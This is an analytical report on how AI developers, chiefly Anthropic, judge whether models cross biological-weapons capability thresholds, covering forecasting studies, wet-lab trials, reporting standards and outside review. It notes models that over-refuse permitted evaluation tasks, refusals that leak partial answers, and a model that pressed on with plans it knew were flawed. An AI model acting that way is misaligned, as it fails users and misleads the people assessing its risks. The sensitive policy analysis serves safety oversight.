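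The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from a defensive exercise in plant biology, an earlier version of the one Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.1. Three teams each had a plant disease specialist, and two of those specialists were world-leading. The other three teams each had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. In separate tests, several experts also said the model had supplied work they would normally have sought from a specialist consultant.

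However, reviewers found that Mythos 5 had the same weak ideas and poor judgement as the other Mythos models. It sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results on short tests because, in its experience, AI models tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tasks.

Anthropic's conclusion depends partly on how much expertise a model has to replace. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 does not substitute for "most forms of world-class human expertise", but that it might now do so in a few areas. The definition refers to recruiting *one* of a small number of specialists, so the model could be enough for a team that lacked a specialist in one of those areas. Anthropic seems to have required broader ability. That reading is reasonable, because the definition covers a whole project from design to deployment, but the narrower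 reading is reasonable too.

The definition had also changed. In May 2025, Anthropic gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way a model could reach the equivalent threshold for state programmes. In April 2026, according to the unofficial summary *CB Threat Models*, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. At least on help and speed, the June finding on Mythos 5 would be hard to reconcile with a "below the threshold" verdict under either older wording.

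Anthropic had a good reason to change the April wording, which was so broad that it already covered many models. The revision was only partly a relaxation, since the April version required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and the current one covers damage on a similar scale. But "below CB-2" meant something different in June than it would have in April, which matters when comparing Anthropic's verdicts over time.

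The broader biology safeguards that Anthropic adopted for this model restrict what customers can do with it. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, sophisticated state could have a "significant chance" of getting the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its weights. The safeguards are therefore weakest against some of the actors CB-2 is meant to cover. Anthropic judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model.

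### Warning levels

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is much easier to support the conclusion that a model hasn't crossed a threshold like CB-2 than the conclusion that it has. Its main example is the Mythos 5 decision. A company can show that a model hasn't crossed the threshold by pointing to one missing or doubtful step, but showing that it has takes evidence close to a complete weapons project, which nobody can ethically collect. This pushes decisions towards "not crossed" even if everyone is acting in good faith.

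The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add lower levels between them, each tied to a particular bottleneck. The triggers would be things a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task or how much they have to correct the model's work. The company would say in advance what it would do at each level. If a model reached one, the company would have to justify *not* tightening its safeguards.

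Anthropic already acts in this middle ground, as its restrictions on Fable 5 show, but it decides what to do case by case. Outsiders could hold the company to a published level, and an inconvenient result would be harder to explain away. This is the best argument for the proposal, and it would apply even if the new level had required exactly what Anthropic did in June.

The hard part is setting the levels, which the author leaves to people with more expertise. Anthropic's own figures show how a trigger based on time could go wrong. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5 in June would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In November, the equivalent estimate for the stronger Mythos 5.2 was 15 days. A 30-day trigger would have gone off for the weaker model but not the stronger one. The two figures can't be compared because the tasks were different. A time-based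 trigger would need the same task each time, preferably with a second group doing it unaided.

More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model had a 10% chance of setting off each of five independent triggers, it would have a 41% chance of setting off at least one. That false-alarm rate would be tolerable if the first level led only to closer testing, but not if every level led to broad restrictions.

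### From a test result to a change in risk

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds. A company that sets a capability threshold makes an assumption about risk, even if it doesn't state it. Some forecasters have tried to quantify that assumption.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked each person to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then to estimate it again supposing that AI models had achieved a particular test result. The difference between the two estimates is how much the forecaster thinks the result should change our view of the risk.

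The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That fivefold increase adds 1.2 percentage points of risk, or about one more such epidemic every 80 years.

Most participants expected models to reach this level only after 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. If the experts had meant their answers literally, they should have raised their risk estimate to about 1.5%.

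That doesn't seem to have happened. In Parry and colleagues' later survey for the same institute, the median was 0.3% again. The participants and the exact question were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that forecasters give the test result less weight now that it has happened than they did when it was hypothetical. One possible reason is that someone who imagines a model passing a hard test years early also imagines faster progress in AI generally, and raises their estimate for both reasons. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore isn't necessarily the effect of the test score alone.

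Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with newer models. The median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if about 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of those with models did, and 1.3% if half the participants did. A tenfold rise in success increased the estimated risk only about fourfold. The risk rose by roughly 0.2 percentage points for every ten points of extra success. The forecasts followed the difference in success rates much more closely than the ratio, which gives some support for setting a cut-off for laboratory trials in percentage points.

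The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Before they knew the trial's results, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. Some of the narrowing probably came from learning, but people also tend to move towards the group when they see what others think.

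In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built an estimate from parts instead of asking for a single number. His model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, then accounts for the chance that the authorities stop them, the chance that an epidemic follows, and the number of deaths. He took the figures from past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and the forecasting survey.

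In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus, and also helps with planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage, which Righetti says would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. The 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% without AI assistance and 0.15% to 13% with it, overlap considerably. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

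This is a better basis for a cut-off than a single overall guess, because people who disagree can see which part they disagree about. The result is still no more reliable than its least certain figure, and hardly any data exist on how many people would attempt an attack. It also covers only lone attackers and very small groups, so it can't be used to set a threshold for states.

A ten-point rise means different things in Righetti's scenario and the Amazon trial. In Righetti's scenario, it is a rise in the chance that someone could actually make a virus. His baseline for science graduates is about 1%, so ten more points would make them roughly 11 times as likely to succeed. In the Amazon trial, it is a change in an expert's opinion of a written plan. A developer that adopted a ten-point threshold without its definition could set a much stricter or looser rule than it intended.

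### False alarms and missed dangers

A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also restricts more harmless ones, so the right level depends on how much harm would come from missing a dangerous model compared with restricting a harmless one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough idea of the cost of missing a danger. The experts estimated that if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be 1.25%. That risk would fall to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and made safeguards hard to evade, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This cut of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. Righetti's figures imply a value of about $8 million per death, which makes the measures worth at least $7 billion a year. If there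 were only a one-in-ten chance that models had become so capable, the measures would still be worth about $700 million a year.

These calculations are crude, and they cover the benefit of the whole package of measures rather than of one company's filter. They also leave out illness and economic damage, which would raise the total. But they suggest that missing a danger could easily cost more than most precautions a single developer might take.

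The harm from a false alarm is harder to estimate, and nobody appears to have published a good figure for it. It depends heavily on what happens after a question is blocked. In Anthropic's own apps, a question that Fable 5's safeguards block goes to a weaker Claude model, which can often still answer it, so a false alarm may be only a minor nuisance. Developers who build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, so a false alarm can stop their work.

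Using one cut-off for every response therefore makes little sense. Closer monitoring takes few resources and is easy to reverse, so a developer could reasonably start it on weaker evidence than would justify blocking answers on whole areas of biology or withdrawing a model from everyone.

Deciding on the response beforehand also reduces the harm from false alarms. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, written after Fable's users had lost and regained access to the model, warns that a model with dangerous biological abilities could provoke the same kind of improvised reaction. SecureBio thinks improvising would be more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity, because biological abilities are harder to measure and biological harm can spread by itself. An official with only days to choose between doing nothing and withdrawing a model is likely to seriously underreact or overreact,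 however carefully the evaluators set the cut-off.

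## What a thorough programme would include

Even if evaluators agreed on how much uplift is dangerous, they would still need a programme that could detect it in time. No published plan seems to describe one in full, but several proposals complement each other fairly well. Righetti's February 2026 post for METR covers which studies to run and how often. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should publish about their tests. MCNAIR's recommendations after Mythos 5.1 mostly concern elicitation and outside review. The agreement between the first two is less impressive than it looks, because Righetti is also the corresponding author of the STREAM paper.

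| Requirement | Who proposes it | Present practice |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests of every release | Righetti; MCNAIR wants new ones for CB-2 | Leading developers run them, but their models now pass many of the older tests |
| Wet-lab trials about twice a year | Righetti | One large published trial, from 2025 |
| Pilot studies with experts | Righetti; MCNAIR wants larger panels | Written exercises, usually of 16 hours or less |
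| Cut-offs fixed in advance | McCaslin and colleagues; Righetti | Common for automated tests, rarer for expert judgements |
| Adequate elicitation | MCNAIR | Developers often use helpful-only models, but sometimes with small computing budgets |
| Safeguards ready before results | Righetti | Anthropic and OpenAI already apply them to their leading models |
| Detailed reporting | McCaslin and colleagues | Patchy, even in the best reports |
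| Outside assessment | MCNAIR | Published for OpenAI's models, but not for Anthropic's CB-2 decisions |

The last column mostly describes Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish the most.

### Quick tests checked by slower trials

In Righetti's plan, developers would keep using benchmarks for every release, and wet-lab trials would check whether the scores predict real help. There might be two trials a year at first and more later. If a trial found that a model scoring 60% on a virology benchmark hardly helped novices in the laboratory, a developer could worry less about a new model that scores 61%. The trial would be a poor guide to a model that scores 80%, because nobody would have tested how much a model with that score helps novices in the laboratory.

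*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of when models should refuse biology questions, also makes the case for rigorous wet-lab validation.

Two trials a year would not be enough to produce results within six months of every release. If trials started every six months, lasted eight weeks and took as long to analyse as the 2025 trial, results for a model released just after a trial began would be published about 14 months after its release. Cutting the analysis to one month would reduce this to about nine months. Righetti suggests that if policymakers needed constant evidence, organisers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as models came out.

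The programme would run Righetti's proposed pilot studies of expert teams alongside these trials. MCNAIR recommends only that Anthropic include more experts in the exercises it already runs.

Reflection, another AI company, says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. For Beam itself, the company ran only a small written-planning trial with novices.

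### Reversible and irreversible releases

Righetti's timetable applies only if the developer can at least partly reverse the release, for example by tightening the safeguards after a bad result. He thinks a higher level of risk may be tolerable for a few months before then, if misuse is unlikely in that time.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can substantially change a model's safeguards after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could have used the same control to tighten the safeguards. But no developer can make users forget what they have learned, and tighter filters would not affect a stolen copy of the model.

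Publishing a model's weights removes this control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If a trial reveals the problem after nine months and the developer then fixes it completely, the model has added about 0.75 points. If the weights are public and people use the model for five years, it adds about five points. The real difference might be smaller, because people would probably move on to newer models, but the developer could not shorten the five years.

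Righetti's condition therefore implies that a trial of a potentially dangerous open-weight model must finish before the developer publishes the weights. The developer could offer the model on its own servers in the meantime, but the delay would still be a sacrifice, because a model can lose much of its commercial value in nine months.

Many open-weight models would not need to wait, because a model that does badly on well-run benchmarks is unlikely to be dangerous. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model whose weights Meta has published, and the chemical and biological tests in the report's overview are all benchmarks. Relying on benchmarks is reasonable when a model does badly on them, but they can't rule out danger from a model that outscores virologists, and a developer that guesses wrong can't recall weights it has published.

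Righetti points out that outsiders may take months after a model's release to build tools that make it more useful. A trial before release would miss this improvement, and if the weights are public, nobody could respond by changing the model.

A programme could also test whether a new model adds anything to what people already have. Reflection compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each person wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. If the new model were no more helpful, releasing it would change little. But Reflection acknowledges that its result is not statistically significant, and a trial that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The comparison also misses small gains that add up over several releases.

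### Decisions to make before the results

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In their invented example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot experiments like an expert. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, and leads to further testing.

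Righetti adds that companies should decide in advance which trial results would make them strengthen their safeguards. Amazon set its criteria before its planning trial, but companies do not yet normally do this for the hardest judgements. After reading the Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz described Anthropic's risk assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thought most of the resulting decisions were good.

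A cut-off is useful only if the testers get the model's best work. For the sequence-design test, MCNAIR asks Anthropic to raise the computing budget, publish how the score changes with more computing, or justify the present limit. The extra computing would be cheap, and the main obstacle is probably time. Anthropic charges at most $40 per million tokens for the 5.2 models in their standard mode, so running all eight attempts with ten times the original token allowance would cost no more than $3,200 at public prices, excluding any charge for the machines that run the model's tools.

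Safeguards take longer to prepare, so Righetti distinguishes between when a company should start building them and when they must work reliably. He expects early use to also reduce false alarms, because developers can learn from customers' complaints. Anthropic's large cut in Fable 5's biology blocks supports this, though it also shows how many unnecessary blocks early users faced.

Developers also have to check that their safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. One of the company's models searched the affected conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red teaming, and found no clearly concerning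 misuse. This is reassuring, but Anthropic was investigating its own mistake, and its staff relied on the model to find the conversations worth reading. Anthropic also admitted that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, in six groups:

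- which threat the test concerns, and what its results could show
- how the test works and how people or programs grade it
- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its ability
- the model's scores, with their uncertainty
- how people perform on the same test, or another comparison
- what the developer concludes, and what would change its mind

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so 22 or 23 apply to a typical test. The information has to be in the report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

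The criteria on conclusions are the most demanding. A developer has to describe any notable disagreements over what the results mean, predict how models will perform in the near future, and disclose how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release. Readers could use that disclosure to judge whether anyone had time to act on a bad result.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three were weak on examples of test questions and on elicitation conditions. Each included useful details that the others left out, so the developers could have improved their reports by copying one another.

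Developers sometimes have a security reason to withhold example questions, but they seldom have one to withhold how long a model was given or which tools it used. Reporting may have improved since then. Publishing such details lets others scrutinise an evaluation. MCNAIR, for example, could criticise Anthropic's computing budget only because Anthropic had published it.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score full marks for a clear account of a bad test. Its first version is also designed for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, while Anthropic's CB-2 decisions depend mainly on red teaming and planning exercises. The standard would therefore mainly improve the reporting of benchmarks, which Epoch AI had already found easier to interpret than developers' other tests.

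### How much to publish

Readers need detail to judge a test, but some of that detail could help an attacker. A full account of a model's best answers might contain usable instructions. Even a vague description can draw attention to an idea that few people have considered, which is why OpenAI withheld what its two pandemic experts found.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest two compromises. A developer can publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as long as the rest shows how hard the task is. Their example hides the pathogen and every step of the method, but shows how long the missing passages are and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. If the material is too sensitive even for this, the developer can give it in full to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The developer then loses no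 marks for the omission.

The second compromise works only if the outside body is competent and free to publish an unfavourable statement. Readers also can't check the conclusion. That is probably unavoidable for the most dangerous material, but it should not be an excuse for hiding everything else. The number of participants, the scoring range and the cut-off are seldom useful to an attacker.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The full version has more information that could help attackers, but also more proprietary information and unfinished analysis. Readers can't tell whether a company left something out for public safety or for its own benefit unless it gives the reason for each omission.

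RAND has proposed a similar compromise for research data. Its plan for tiered access, which Owens (2026) describes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, would let legitimate scientists still use the biological datasets most open to misuse. As with a confidential review of test results, the difficulty is that someone has to decide who counts as legitimate.

### Who checks the developer's work

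Outsiders can test a model themselves or review the evidence its developer collected. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it could access from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the external biology filter switched off. The newer version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and any expert who had taken the test. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours in total talking to the two versions.

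Both versions still had their refusal training after the filter was switched off, so neither was a helpful-only model. The newer one answered nearly all the benchmark questions, but it refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. Refusals also stopped two of the biologists from finding the limits of its knowledge in their own fields. The results therefore reflected refusals as well as ability in the areas where ability mattered most.

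The assessment also found that some refusals still contained part of the answer, so counting refusals would have overstated the protection. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. It concluded that planning help for experts remained a critical concern. In a week, SecureBio could discover these problems but not resolve them. OpenAI gave it more time with GPT-6.2 in the autumn.

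MCNAIR complains that Anthropic did less than this for Mythos 5.1. The company gave outsiders a near-final version to assess other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical or biological risk. MCNAIR considers this highly concerning because the CB-2 decision depends so much on subjective evidence. At a minimum, it wants an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. It cites SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as a description of this kind of assessment.

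Outside organisations took part in Anthropic's biology testing. Frontier Design Group helped run the crop exercise, and Dyno Therapeutics supplied the sequence tasks. But helping to collect evidence is different from judging whether it supports the company's conclusion.

Such a judgement can identify conclusions that a developer's report doesn't adequately support. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, using some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published its original review and an updated version, and explained the differences. Anthropic can evidently share confidential evidence with a critic, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain why no similar review has been published for CB-2.

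The 5.2 release does not appear to have changed this. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release, but only for its ability to do AI research. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Mowshowitz lists the UK AI Security Institute's testing among the alignment results, and the biology results he quotes come from Anthropic's own exercises. Nobody seems to have published an independent assessment of the CB-2 decision by early December 2026, though a government may have made one privately.

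Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an external audit of a risk report. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not done so by August.

### What governments do now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both test models before release, mostly by agreement with developers. They can obtain secret threat information that companies and nonprofits can't, so they are well suited to check the most sensitive results. But the public often learns only the findings that the developer chooses to report.

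In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

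Thirty days is more than four times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, so it is enough for benchmarks and some red teaming, but it is much too short for a trial like the one in 2025. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders can't tell how much biology it covers.

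The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. McCaslin and colleagues name tests of dangerous capabilities as a key part of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. In July 2026, the EU postponed some of the Act's other duties, which concern high-risk uses of AI, to 2027 and 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

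Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators inside a company could begin work before a model was finished, which would give them more time than a short period of early access would.

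Anthropic supports regulation in principle. Its proposed legal framework for the largest developers treats biological weapons as a priority risk and would have a government agency review at least once a year which companies the rules cover. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's view that the government should be able to block a model that it finds unacceptably risky "in light of third-party assessment". No outside assessment of Anthropic's own CB-2 decisions has been published, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

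### Secret studies and who would pay

Evaluators may need secret information, such as what a foreign programme can already do, to answer some questions about state teams. Righetti would like AI institutes to have the power to arrange more national security partnerships between governments and companies. A national laboratory such as Los Alamos could also do this work, since it has staff with security clearances and has already run a harmless pilot study with novices.

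The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research but bans developing weapons, even in classified work. A classified study could use better intelligence and more dangerous written material than a public one, but it would still be limited to plans or harmless substitutes. Foreign governments might also suspect that it was a cover for weapons research, especially if it used expert teams. The published proposals do not specify who would approve such a study or how allies would check its findings.

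Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their money for wet-lab trials, or that government institutes could run them. Pooling would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, though the industry would still be paying for tests of its own models. Public funding would avoid that problem, but the programme could lose support if political priorities changed.

At the 2025 price of $1.9 million, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or $760,000 per developer if five split the cost equally. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of a low success rate would need about 640 participants. At the 2025 cost per person, that comes to $7.9 million a trial, or nearly $16 million a year for two. The estimate of $7.9 million is probably too high, because much of the 2025 cost was fixed, but it is a better guide than $1.9 million to the cost of a trial that gives a clear result.

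Expert conversations are cheap by comparison. SecureBio's biologists spent 22 hours with GPT-5.5, which would cost $3,300 to $5,500 in wages at the $150 to $250 an hour that MCNAIR uses for research scientists. Following STREAM should also cost little, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria and supply a three-page template. Nobody appears to have published a price for wet-lab studies of expert teams or for keeping safeguards ready in advance, and these could easily be the most expensive parts of the programme.
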